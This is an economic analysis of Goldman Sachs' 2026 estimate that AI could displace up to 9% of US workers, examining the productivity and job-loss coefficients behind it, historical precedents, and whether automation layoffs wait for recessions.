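If AI let each worker produce much more, employers could employ fewer people. The clearest gains are in customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the Stanford payroll study, worked with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond to study more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped the agents resolve 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved the most, while experienced agents hardly improved.

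With a 15% gain in productivity, a company with 1,000 call center agents could answer the same number of customers with about 870. It might lay off the other 130. But call centers have high turnover, so it could also reach 870 in a few months by not replacing those who leave.

A 2025 study of software developers had a very different result. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Their mistaken estimates are a good reason to distrust surveys in which people judge their own gains. The measured slowdown is not a good guide to current models, however. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, it saw signs of a speedup but couldn't measure it reliably, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks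 without AI.

AI's gains on single tasks have been hard to find in company-wide results. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in hours or pay in Denmark, and most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. On average, those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, much less than the 15% gain Goldman assumes it will eventually bring.

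In September, Goldman Sachs put AI's net contribution to measured US economic growth at about 0.1 percentage point. That is low given the boom in data centers, partly because imported chips and servers don't count as US output. The bank thinks large productivity gains depend on companies adopting AI widely.

All of the workplace studies measured models much weaker than Fable 5.2, which had been available for less than a month when the November payroll figures came out. Their null results are good evidence that AI had not made most workers dispensable by 2025, but they don't rule out that the models of late 2026 will. Epoch's test is more relevant to that question because it used current models, which still needed someone to check and correct their work.

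## How Goldman estimates that 9% of workers could be displaced

Goldman estimated displacement by multiplying two numbers. In a note published on October 22, 2026, Joseph Briggs assumed that AI will eventually raise productivity, or output per hour of work, by 15%. He also estimated that up to 0.6% of workers lost their jobs for each 1% that past technologies added to productivity. Fifteen times 0.6 is 9, so up to 9% of workers could lose their present jobs during the transition to AI. Each 1% gain in productivity also cut hiring by about 0.2 points, so slower hiring would add a further 3% drag on employment (15 times 0.2).

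An error in either number changes the result proportionally. The same method gives 3% of workers displaced if AI raises productivity by only 5%, and 18% if AI raises it by 30%.

### Where the 15% comes from

Goldman published the reasoning behind the 15% in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started from O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. It sorts work into 39 activities, and the economists judged that AI could automate 13 of them. O*NET also rates the difficulty of each activity on a seven-point scale, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4. They then estimated the share of each occupation's work that AI could take over, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They left out occupations that involve a lot of physical or outdoor work.

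Goldman's economists found that AI could automate about a quarter of US work, including 46% of office and administrative support but only 6% of construction. They estimated that once businesses had widely adopted AI, it would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, leaving productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

If the whole economy did the same work in 25% fewer hours, output per hour would rise by a third. Goldman's 15% is less than half of that, which allows for tasks that employers never hand over to AI and for saved time that produces nothing. But Goldman also counted new jobs as one source of the boom in its 2023 paper, so the 15% partly depends on displaced workers finding other work.

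Goldman still uses 15% even though AI has improved enormously since 2023, and its method is not very sensitive to better AI. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed a "much more powerful" AI, the share of work it could automate rose only from 25% to 27%. This is probably because they had fixed the list of 13 activities in advance, so a better AI could do harder versions of those activities but nothing else. The share rose substantially, to 35%, only when they included robots. If AI can now do office work outside those 13 activities, 15% may be too low.

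The gains measured so far suggest that Goldman's estimate may be too high. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman found in March 2026 that productivity gains were still concentrated among programmers and customer service representatives. The bank's own staff have also disagreed about the long-run gain. In a Goldman Sachs (2024) report, the bank's analyst Jim Covello argued that AI wasn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost, and MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected little benefit to the US economy within ten years. Covello's argument looks much weaker now that the best agent can complete two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects. Acemoglu's doubts are harder to dismiss, because they concern how much of the economy will benefit in that time.

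### How many jobs past technologies cost

Productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to technology. In a boom, for example, factories run their machines for longer and staff work harder, so output per hour goes up. To measure how technology affects jobs, economists therefore look for "technology shocks", improvements in productivity that they can't explain by the state of the economy.

According to 赵, Briggs looked for these shocks in national data and by comparing industries. The industry comparison used a measure of output per unit of labor and capital that corrects for how intensively firms use both. The table shows what followed each 1% gain in productivity from technology.

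| Effect of a 1% gain | National data | Industry data |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate at its peak | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Job losses, added up over time | Up 0.5 to 0.6 points | Up about 0.6 points |
| Hiring | Down about 0.2 points | Down about 0.2 points |

In the national data, the rise in unemployment faded after about two years. The 9% estimate uses 0.6, the top of the range for job losses. Using 0.5 would give 7.5%, which is why Briggs wrote "up to".

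The two methods agree closely, which makes the 0.6 more believable, but they probably capture many of the same events because national productivity combines the productivity of individual industries. Their agreement doesn't support the 15%, because neither method tests it.

An older academic study partly supports Briggs. *The Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (Canova, Lopez-Salido and Michelacci, 2012) used US data from 1967 to early 2010 and assumed that only technology can change productivity permanently. It separated technology that makes equipment cheaper or better from all other improvements, which economists call neutral. To do this, it used the price of equipment, assuming that only the first kind lowers it permanently.

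After a neutral improvement, unemployment rose, and almost 90% of the immediate rise came from people losing their jobs. A year later, job losses explained only about 20% of the remaining increase, and the rest came from unemployed people taking longer to find work. Their chances of finding a job took up to six years to return to normal.

But after equipment improved, unemployment fell and people worked more hours. Canova and colleagues suggest that employers can usually give better equipment to workers in existing jobs, while neutral improvements make some jobs obsolete and create others elsewhere.

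It isn't obvious which kind AI is. If Carla, the billing clerk in Ohio, gets an AI assistant that drafts her letters to hospitals, that resembles better equipment. If the insurer rebuilds its billing department around AI agents and no longer needs her, that is closer to a neutral improvement. The first kind of use seems more common so far, since most businesses that adopted AI told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing else to use it. If this continued, multiplying by 0.6 could greatly overstate how many people lose their jobs.

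### How 6% to 7% became 9%

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), published that August, estimated displacement at 6% to 7% of US workers, assuming the same 15% productivity gain. By June 2026, Briggs had raised the estimate to 9%. This increased the estimated number of displaced workers from roughly 11 million, the figure Fortune (2026) gave in March, to 15 million.

The estimate rose because Goldman changed its method. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that the old estimate was based on the "stock" of unemployed workers and the new one on the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. Suppose an insurer replaces ten billing clerks with AI every month for ten months, and each clerk takes three months to find another job. At most about 30 of them are unemployed at any time, but AI has displaced 100 by the end. An estimate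 based on unemployment will tend to miss many of those who found work quickly.

Dividing the old estimate by 15 implies that each 1% gain in productivity displaces a little over 0.4% of workers, compared with 0.6% now. This difference comes from the method, not from more pessimistic assumptions about AI itself, so the increase from 6% to 9% isn't evidence that the danger grew between 2025 and 2026. The uncertainty is also much larger than the revision. In 2025, Briggs and Dong wrote that displacement could range from 3% to 14% under different assumptions, or about 5 million to 24 million people.

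Briggs's wording also seemed to change, but that doesn't show a change of view. Lichtenberg pointed out that in June Briggs first described the 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", while the October note called them "displaced". In the Goldman Sachs podcast transcript from June, however, Briggs used both words within a minute or so, and the bank had written of displacement since at least August 2025.

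The 0.6 measures only displacement. The forecast that displaced workers will find new jobs is separate. Briggs defended it in June by pointing out that the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. He argued that creating jobs just 5% faster would be more than enough to absorb everyone AI displaces.

That comes to an extra 1.5 million jobs a year, just enough to offset the losses if AI displaced 15 million workers over ten years. It wouldn't offset the 3% drag from slower hiring, which is another 5 million jobs. Job creation would have to be nearly 7% faster to offset both. That still seems achievable over a decade, but Briggs's coefficients show hiring falling after a gain in productivity, so the extra jobs may arrive well after the losses.

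### What 15 million displacements would look like

These calculations are rough and are not Goldman's. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million displacements would be 125,000 a month. (The older estimate of 11 million would be about 92,000.) US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, so even if every displaced worker were laid off, AI would add about 8% to the monthly total.

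That would have raised September's layoff rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Someone watching only the national figures could therefore miss the entire transition that Goldman predicts.

A faster transition would be much easier to notice. The next table compares a 15% productivity gain over ten years with the same gain over three.

| | Over ten years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain per year | 1.5% | 5% |
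| Workers displaced per month | 125,000 | 417,000 |
| Compared with layoffs in September 2026 | 8% | 26% |
| Rise in unemployment, using Briggs's coefficients | 0.45 to 0.6 points | 1.5 to 2 points |
| Rise if each displaced worker is jobless for a year | 0.9 points | 3 points |

The first unemployment estimate multiplies each year's productivity gain by 0.3 to 0.4. For the ten-year case, it comes close to the half a point Goldman published in August 2025 and the 0.6 points it published in March 2026. The second is a simple upper estimate for people who find work within a year, and it is consistent with Briggs's statement in June that the rise would stay below one point.

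If the same displacement happened over three years, unemployment would rise from 4% to between 5.5% and 7%. The lower end is probably too low, because each year's job losses would arrive before the labor market had recovered from the previous year's. The coefficients are also less reliable in this scenario. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War, so there is little precedent for a single technology adding 5% a year.

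The transition could also take much longer than ten years. Goldman Sachs earlier forecast that AI would start to measurably affect US output in 2027 and would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. At that rate, a 15% gain would take more than 35 years. Either Goldman expects growth to speed up a lot after 2034, or it has become more optimistic about how fast businesses will adopt AI.

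In June, Briggs estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, about a tenth of the forecast's eventual pace of 125,000. That is roughly what his formula would predict if AI had barely raised productivity yet. In April, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 0.1 points to unemployment over the previous year, which the coefficients translate to a productivity gain of about 0.3%. A gain of that size would displace around 25,000 workers a month, which matches Peng's estimate of the jobs AI was eliminating, not counting those it added. The match is partly luck, because the 0.1 points already allows for the added jobs. Even so, small losses now are compatible with large ones later, provided the productivity gains arrive.

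### Photo processors, file clerks and bank tellers

Briggs's third method looked at 25 occupations that technology has already disrupted, including photo processors, typists, meter readers, travel agents and longshoremen. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the disruption began. Photo processors lost the most, almost 60% of their jobs, as people switched to digital cameras.

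Goldman didn't use these results to calculate the 9%. The bank picked the jobs where technology had reduced demand for workers the most, so its list excludes occupations that survived a similar technology. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit for the occupations that AI affects most, as Goldman acknowledges.

The choice of starting date can also change the result a lot. Bank tellers are on the list, and cash machines and mobile banking both took over some of their work. But the number of American tellers kept rising for decades after cash machines appeared in the 1970s, partly because cheaper branches let banks open more, and fell steeply only later. Someone who studied only the first five years of cash machines would have concluded that they didn't harm tellers.

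Briggs also checked whether these occupations shrank because more people left or because employers hired fewer. The annual separation rate rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In 17, the rise in departures explained most of the decline in employment.

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 file clerks, 300 leave each year and employers hire 300 replacements. Then companies move their files onto computers. If the leaving and hiring rates change by those averages, 338 clerks leave in the first year and employers hire 293. That eliminates 45 jobs, 38 of them because more clerks left. After five years at the same rates, about 200 jobs are gone.

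Briggs's coefficients imply that three workers lose their present jobs to technology for every job lost to slower hiring. AI's effect so far looks almost the opposite, since the Stanford payroll study, the Harvard study of résumés and the Danish central bank's study of small firms all traced the decline to slower hiring.

One possible explanation is that AI hasn't affected most occupations much yet. A cautious manager might leave posts empty first and start layoffs only after seeing that AI can do the work. In that case, separations should rise as more businesses adopt AI, which would support Goldman's forecast of a larger effect after 2027. The historical averages also include recessions, when displacement was worse according to Briggs's findings, whereas the economy grew throughout 2026.

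Another explanation is that AI replaces beginners more easily than experienced staff, whereas the decline of film eliminated photo processing jobs for both. An experienced billing clerk may keep her job because she knows which hospitals will negotiate, while the insurer no longer needs a trainee to draft the letters. If AI continues to replace mainly beginners, as many jobs could disappear as Goldman expects with few layoffs, because most of the loss would come from employers not hiring new people.

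A third possibility is that some of the people who left the 25 occupations quit before they could be laid off. A typist who expected demand for typists to fall, for example, might have retrained for another occupation. If some workers left this way, a forecast of 9% displacement implies fewer than 15 million layoffs. Few people are quitting in 2026, however, so such departures may be unusually rare now.

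The evidence doesn't yet clearly favor any of these, though the second fits the payroll data best. Goldman concluded from the historical pattern that investors should watch AI-related layoffs, because hiring plans may react too slowly. So far, watching layoffs would have misled them, because announced AI layoffs had almost stopped by October, even as Goldman found the effect on employment spreading to more industries.

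### Whether past technologies are a good guide

Both the 0.6 figure and the two-year recovery are based on the assumption that AI will affect jobs roughly as earlier technologies did. Neil Thompson, who studies technology and work at MIT, gave several reasons in the June podcast to expect that employers will at least adopt AI in a similar way. Before an employer can hand a task to AI, the AI must be able to do it, have all the information it needs, and cost little enough to make the change worthwhile. A system that checks in patients at a doctor's office, for example, soon needs access to private medical records. In the 1980s people listed many routine tasks that computers might take over, and only a fraction have been automated since.

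Thompson also argued that the effect on an occupation depends on which part of the work a technology takes over. Spell-checkers took over the part of proofreading that required the least expertise. There are fewer proofreaders now, but they earn more because the remaining work is harder. Satellite navigation took over the part of taxi driving that required the most expertise, knowing the streets. Pay fell, but far more people now drive for a living. A single coefficient for the whole economy averages over cases like these, so it is a poor guide to any particular job. The average will also shift if AI takes over a different mix of tasks.

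The main reason to doubt the comparison is how many kinds of work AI can do. Film processors could look for office work that digital cameras hadn't affected, but people who lose an office job to AI may find that AI can do much of their next job too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers displaced by AI are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the new job tends to be exposed to AI too. The delay is close to the extra month that Mei and Rindels found for past technologies, which supports using history as a guide. The second finding is more worrying, because the same person could lose two or three jobs in a decade. The 15 million would then be a count of displacements, and fewer people would be displaced, but some of them repeatedly.

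Thompson replied that Excel does only a few things, but nobody worries that it will multiply wrongly, whereas AI can attempt almost anything and sometimes gets it wrong. That makes AI easier to use as a tool than as a part of the process that nobody checks. Epoch's tests in November 2026 were consistent with this. It is a good argument about present models, but AI is improving too fast to rely on it for ten years.

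There is also more than one historical precedent for what happens to displaced workers. Briggs relies on the long record of new kinds of work replacing old ones. In an August 2025 report, he and Dong estimated that about 60% of Americans work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu accepts that record but said in the podcast that "no general law of economics" makes job creation keep up with job destruction. In the 1950s and 1960s, job creation outpaced job destruction, and wages rose faster than productivity. Since the late 1970s, too few jobs have mostly been created to replace those lost by workers without a college degree, and many men in that group have dropped out of the workforce.

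The unemployment rate doesn't count these men, so it can return to normal within two years even if some displaced workers never work again. The historical data are therefore stronger evidence for Briggs's claim that unemployment returns to normal than for his expectation that displaced workers will find new jobs.

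## Whether automation layoffs wait for a recession

Goldman estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers but didn't say when. In the same October 2026 note, Joseph Briggs argued that the layoffs would probably come in a recession. Lichtenberg reported that Briggs based this on past decades, concluding that relatively few people lose their jobs to automation while the economy is healthy and many more do once it slows. If he is right, the low layoffs of 2026 are what we should expect in a growing economy, and we can infer little from them about what employers will do in a downturn.

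Two of Briggs's colleagues had made the same argument a year earlier. In a note of October 13, 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei expected "jobless growth" to become normal to some degree (Lichtenberg 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). Outside health care, employers had recently been cutting more jobs than they added, while output kept growing. Mericle and Mei expected most future growth to come from productivity, helped by AI, because an aging population and lower immigration would keep the workforce from growing much.

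Goldman Sachs doubted the boldest predictions of very high unemployment, but warned that AI's full effect on jobs might not show until a recession, because companies use recessions to lay off people in less productive areas. It thought this especially likely when a recession follows a productivity boom, during which firms may have hired too many people.

### Goldman's evidence

Briggs's main chart shows the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. The share held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward. Computers and machinery improved throughout those decades, which suggests that something other than technology determined when the jobs disappeared.

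Briggs also compared industries and found that unemployment usually rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points after a 1% gain in productivity. When national unemployment was already rising, the increase was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger, which is between a quarter and two-thirds more.

He found a similar pattern in his 25 disrupted occupations. According to 赵, these occupations lost an extra 4% of their jobs over the five years after the disruption began for every percentage point increase in the national unemployment rate.

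Suppose a city has 1,000 typists when word processors arrive. If it matches Goldman's average, 250 of those jobs disappear within five years. If national unemployment also rises by an extra three points, another 120 disappear. The average decline still accounts for about two-thirds of the 370 lost jobs. Roughly 30 of the 120 jobs lost in the recession would have gone even without word processors, because a three-point rise in unemployment means that about 3% of all workers have lost their jobs.

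The average of 250 already includes some bad years, so the loss in a steadily growing economy would be somewhat smaller. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the staircase, which suggests that nearly all of the loss comes in recessions. One reason may be that Goldman picked the occupations that technology hit hardest, where automation may have saved employers so much money that they saw no reason to wait for a recession.

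Goldman's industry figures also imply that if AI raises productivity by 1.5% a year, a recession would increase AI's effect on unemployment by only 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points. By comparison, even the mild recession of 2001 raised the unemployment rate by about 2 points.

Unemployment would rise much more if a recession led employers to make three years' worth of productivity gains in a single year. The same figures imply an increase of 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points, on top of the increase from the recession itself. But the figures don't show whether employers would do this, because they measure the job losses that follow a productivity gain, not how quickly the gains arrive.

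### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

US employment used to recover quickly after recessions. The economists Graetz and Michaels calculated that it rose by an average of more than five percentage points in the first two years of recoveries in the 1970s and 1980s, but by less than one in recoveries since the 1990s. Economists call these recent recoveries "jobless" because output recovers well before employment does.

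In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, first circulated in 2012, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu linked jobless recoveries to the loss of routine jobs. They divided US employment since the late 1960s into routine and non-routine occupations and followed each group through every recession. About nine-tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared in or around recessions. Routine employment recovered after the earlier recessions, but not after those of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09.

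Jaimovich and Siu then recalculated the three recent recoveries as if routine jobs had returned at their old pace, and the jobless recoveries largely disappeared. This shows which jobs were missing, but not that machines had taken them, since foreign competition hit many of the same occupations.

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model that separates movements shared by a whole group of occupations from those specific to one occupation. They found that both routine and non-routine jobs began to behave differently around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the three recessions.

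The best evidence that a slump changes how employers organize work comes from job ads. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly all the vacancies US employers posted online before and after the recession of 2007–09. They compared metropolitan areas by how hard the recession hit them, which they estimated from each area's mix of industries beforehand.

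Employers raised their requirements more in the areas that suffered most. The share of job ads asking for education or experience rose about 5 percentage points more there than in areas that suffered little, and the share asking for computer or analytical skills rose 2 to 3 points more.

Hershbein and Kahn found in a later version of their paper that the higher requirements were still in place at the end of 2015. If employers had raised them only because many people needed work, they should have relaxed them as unemployment fell. Areas and firms that raised requirements more also invested more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office occupations. Pay in those occupations rose relative to other jobs, so the remaining work had probably become harder.

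These office jobs are the closest match in this research to the work AI can do now. But job ads don't show whom employers lay off. Hershbein and Kahn found the same shift in employment, but part of it came from newer firms replacing older ones. According to Dutta's summary of the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn leaned toward the explanation that the recession closed firms that hadn't modernized, while modernized firms survived. A clerk at one of the closed firms would lose her job because her employer failed, so it wouldn't be recorded as an automation layoff.

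### Why reorganizing is cheaper in a slump

The usual explanation for this pattern starts with how managers spend their time. Koenders and Rogerson (2005), in *Organizational dynamics over the business cycle*, built a model in which a manager can either keep production running smoothly or look for wasted work to eliminate. While she reorganizes, her staff work less efficiently. If she succeeds, the number of workers the firm needs falls permanently by a fixed amount.

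Reorganizing makes a firm less efficient across everything it produces, so the firm loses more by doing it when business is busy. Cutting ten unnecessary workers saves the same amount in good times and bad. The firm therefore puts off reorganizing while demand is above a certain level and goes ahead when demand falls below it.

Suppose the insurer that employs Carla has 110 people in its billing department, and AI could do the work of ten of them. Cutting those ten jobs would save $600,000 a year, but installing the system would take up managers' time and slow everyone down for six months. In a busy year, the disruption would cost $1 million in overtime and lost customers. In a slump, it would cost only $300,000, because many clerks would have time to spare. If the managers expect a slump in a year, they wait, because they would lose $600,000 in savings but avoid $700,000 in costs.

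The slump then reduces the department's work by 10%, so the insurer needs 90 productive clerks instead of 100. It also cuts the ten posts that AI can replace, including Carla's, and the department shrinks from 110 people to 90. When business returns to its old level, the insurer hires ten people back, but the other ten jobs are permanently lost.

Waiting saves money only if the recession is fairly close. If it were three years away, the insurer would lose $1.8 million in savings to avoid the same $700,000 in costs, so it should install the system now. In practice, managers can't predict when the next recession will start, and they may put off the change simply because nobody has time for it in a busy year.

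A long boom lets many firms build up a backlog of such changes, and Koenders and Rogerson modeled what happens when they all start on it in a recession. In their example, a firm of about 110 people takes 20 periods on average to complete its changes, and then eliminates ten jobs. Recovering demand adds jobs throughout the economy at a steady rate. Their numbers imply that total employment keeps falling for roughly 8 periods after demand starts to recover if 30% of firms have a backlog, and for roughly 14 if 40% do.

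If every firm could finish automating at once, employment would drop sharply and then start growing immediately. This scenario may fit AI better, because a company can usually install software faster than it can rebuild a production line. A recession with AI might therefore bring more layoffs at the start, but employment might recover faster than it did after 2001 and 2009.

Berger (2012) offers a related explanation in *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries*. Firms grow "fat" in booms and then lay off their unproductive workers in recessions, so they can meet more demand with fewer people. Berger argued that this pattern is fairly recent because unions declined in the 1980s, which made it cheaper to fire people selectively. Marginal Revolution's *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011) quotes his evidence that the old link between the business cycle and output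 per worker weakened most where union coverage fell most.

### Other countries and other explanations

Computers and robots spread through all rich countries, so if they caused jobless recoveries in the United States, similar recoveries should have appeared elsewhere. Graetz and Michaels (2017) checked this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* by studying recoveries from 71 recessions across 28 industries and 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

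They found that output recovered more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, but employment did not. In the recent period, jobs recovered no more slowly in industries with more routine work or in those with more exposure to robots. This evidence is hard to dismiss because it covers far more recessions than a study of the United States alone could.

American companies may behave differently from those in other countries. IZA, a labor research institute that published a version of the study, mentions differences in how countries adopt technology. It also mentions US policies and institutions, such as longer unemployment benefits, which may slow the return to work, and weaker unions, which may make it easier to replace workers during a recession. Graetz and Michaels stressed that they could not yet say which explanation was better.

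*Weathering the Great Recession* (Barth, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports that after 2007 US firms cut employment by proportionately more than output, unlike firms in most other advanced countries. This supports the idea that the United States is unusual. If employers automate in recessions because firing is easy, then technology alone is not enough to cause the layoffs, and Goldman's argument could hold for the United States but fail in much of Europe.

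Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan raised a different objection in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015). Many middle-skill jobs, most of which are routine, are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in recessions regardless of technology. When a car factory lays off a machine operator because fewer people are buying cars, the share of routine jobs falls just as it would if a robot had replaced him.

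This explains well why routine jobs fall in recessions, but it does less to explain why they stopped coming back. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) found that shifts between broad industries could not adequately explain the weak job growth after 2001. Hershbein and Kahn's results are also hard to attribute to manufacturing, because employers raised skill requirements within the same occupations, and did so more in industries that serve local customers than in those that compete with imports.

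Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in finance, software and professional services, which usually depend less on the business cycle than manufacturing and construction do. A recession might therefore put less pressure on these employers to reorganize. The 2001 and 2008 recessions are partial exceptions, because they began with trouble in technology and finance respectively.

Employers may also cut too deeply when they panic. In 2008–09 and in 2020, US firms cut hours more than they normally would for the same fall in output. Output per hour jumped in both recessions. After the first, it grew slowly through the 2010s as firms rebuilt their workforces. If panic explains much of this, many of the lost jobs were never obsolete, and firms later needed people to do them again.

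A recession can also change when firms reorganize without increasing how much they reorganize. Caballero and Hammour, in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, even found that recessions reduce total restructuring over time. Suppose firms normally eliminate 100 outdated jobs a month. In a one-year recession they eliminate 150 a month, but in the two years after it only 70. Over the three years they eliminate 3,480 jobs instead of the usual 3,600.

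This is consistent with Briggs's point about timing, since a recession could still bring a wave of AI layoffs without adding to the total number of workers AI displaces. The timing still matters for workers because, as the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* explains, many people lose the value of their skills at once, instead of a few at a time.

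*What Explains the Recent Jobless Recoveries* reports no general consensus among economists on the causes of jobless recoveries. The explanations it lists are shifts between occupations and industries, surplus staff left over from the boom, changes in the length and depth of recessions, and more flexible use of labor.

### Whether four recessions are enough

The four drops in Briggs's chart are unlikely to have lined up with recessions by chance, since the US economy has been in recession for only about a tenth of the time since 1980. But the timing shows only that routine jobs shrink in recessions, which Foote and Ryan can also explain. It supports Goldman's argument only if automation is the reason those jobs shrink.

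Each recession also had causes that hurt routine jobs directly. The table shows how long payrolls took to return to their pre-recession peak.

| Recession | Did the routine share drop, according to Lichtenberg? | Time for payrolls to recover | What else hurt routine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Yes | 2.3 years | Very high interest rates and a strong dollar |
| 1990–91 | Not mentioned | 2.7 years | Cuts in defense spending |
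| 2001 | Yes | 4 years | The dot-com bust, then rising imports from China |
| 2007–09 | Yes | 6.3 years | The housing crash |
| 2020 | Yes | 2.3 years | Pandemic closures |

Only the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions combine a drop in the routine share with a very slow recovery in jobs. Jaimovich and Siu treat the 1990–91 recession as the start of the pattern, but Lichtenberg doesn't include it among the steps he describes. This could be because the drop was small or because he listed only the clearest steps.

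Koenders and Rogerson predicted that job growth would be slow after a long expansion, and they could add the recovery of 1970 to their evidence, since it followed the long boom of the 1960s. But the expansion that ended in early 2020 was the longest on record, and payrolls recovered from the next recession in little more than two years. The pandemic recession was unusual because the government provided huge support and many employers called back the same workers when they reopened. It's reasonable to exclude it, but that leaves very few cases for testing the prediction.

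Hershbein and Kahn partly avoid this problem by comparing many metropolitan areas, although all of them were in the same recession. Their study makes it fairly likely that a slump can push employers to reorganize office work, but we can't use it to predict how many AI layoffs the next recession would bring.

Some companies, such as Cloudflare and Block, have already cut jobs while their businesses were growing. Announced AI layoffs are too few to refute the claim that most employers wait for a recession, but they show that layoffs can happen without one.

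### What could start the layoffs without a recession

In November, Goldman forecast a larger effect after 2027. If automation layoffs don't come until a recession, that forecast seems to depend on a recession then, but the published accounts of the outlook don't mention one.

The economists may not need to name a year. Six US recessions have begun since 1980, about one every eight years. If recessions came at random at that rate, the chance of one starting in 2028, 2029 or 2030 would be about one in three, and the chance over ten years would be about three in four. Someone who expects the transition to AI to take a decade can therefore expect a recession during it. This justifies predicting that the layoffs will come later, but not that they will come soon after 2027.

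Displacement could also rise slowly, without a recession or a wave of layoffs. According to 赵, Briggs's October note concludes that if the economy stays healthy, the transition will probably be manageable and the effects will emerge gradually. In that case, a "larger impact" might mean that AI eliminates 40,000 jobs a month in 2028, up from the 25,000 that Elsie Peng's estimate implied for early 2026.

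Better AI is the most obvious thing that could speed up the layoffs. In Koenders and Rogerson's model, a firm reorganizes whatever the state of the economy if the savings are large enough compared with the cost. Suppose a new AI system could replace 30 of the insurer's billing clerks instead of ten, raising the savings to $1.8 million a year. If the cost of the disruption also tripled, waiting a year for a slump would mean giving up $1.8 million to avoid $2.1 million, so the insurer might still wait. If the cost only doubled, to $1.4 million, the insurer would reorganize at once.

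How better AI affects the timing of layoffs therefore depends on whether it also becomes easier to install. An AI agent that can use the insurer's existing software, learn its procedures and check its own work would cause much less disruption than one that needs a new billing system. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index don't show whether AI is getting easier to install, because the index measures only the quality of finished work.

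A slump in one industry or company could be enough to trigger automation layoffs. The insurer's decision depends on how busy its own billing department is, so losing a large customer would have the same effect as a national recession. Technology companies laid off hundreds of thousands of people in 2022 and 2023 while the US economy kept growing, partly because they had hired too many during the pandemic. If banks or consulting firms had a similar slump now, they would have far more capable AI available to do the work than technology companies had then.

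Competition could have much the same effect as a recession. If a rival insurer automates its billing and cuts its prices, Carla's employer loses customers and has to cut costs, even if people are buying as much insurance as ever. Employers who had been delaying layoffs might then all make them within a year or two.

The cost of AI itself could also trigger layoffs. According to 赵, Goldman calculated that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for suppliers to earn the profits that investors seem to expect. If an average employee costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for ten million employees. Companies could also cover the cost from higher sales, and some of the spending would be outside the United States, but payroll is an obvious place to look for savings.

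If customers refuse to spend that much, AI investment could fall sharply. This might cause a recession, because building data centers has contributed a good deal to recent US growth. Employers would then have the spare time and financial pressure that Briggs expects to set off automation. AI could still be good enough to replace many billing clerks even if it disappointed investors, so the layoffs might begin while enthusiasm for AI was collapsing.

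## Why employers may keep workers they could replace

Goldman's economists expect employers to lay off workers whom AI can replace, probably once a recession pushes them to reorganize. Some skeptics think managers will keep these workers because they like having staff. Others think that firing is often bad business even when AI can do the work, or that AI leaves people plenty of useful things to do. Articles about the missing layoffs tend to treat these arguments as one. But the arguments lead to different forecasts, because a manager's reluctance to fire people can end after one bad quarter, while useful work could keep them employed for decades.

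### Managers' own interests

In an essay on November 9, 2026, the political writer Richard Hanania imagined a middle manager whose employees make reports and spreadsheets that AI could already produce. Lichtenberg reported that Hanania gave eight reasons why the manager might keep the employees anyway. The first is "To have people to boss around" and the last is "To not feel like a bad guy for cutting jobs." The manager may also want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, or loyal allies when factions in the company fight.

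Hanania concludes that psychology and "sticky norms" limit how efficient an economy can get, though he accepts that some jobs will disappear. He cites World Bank figures to show how little AI has changed the economy so far. The world economy grew by 3.2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025. These figures are weak evidence about how managers behave, because growth could look the same if AI didn't work, if few companies had installed it, or if many had installed it and kept everyone. The figures also end before the much stronger models of 2026.

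In *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* (1963), the economist Oliver Williamson assumed that managers value staff for more than what the staff produce, since a big department brings status, security and often higher pay. Shareholders can't check every post, so as long as profits are high enough to satisfy them, managers can spend some of the excess on people the company doesn't need.

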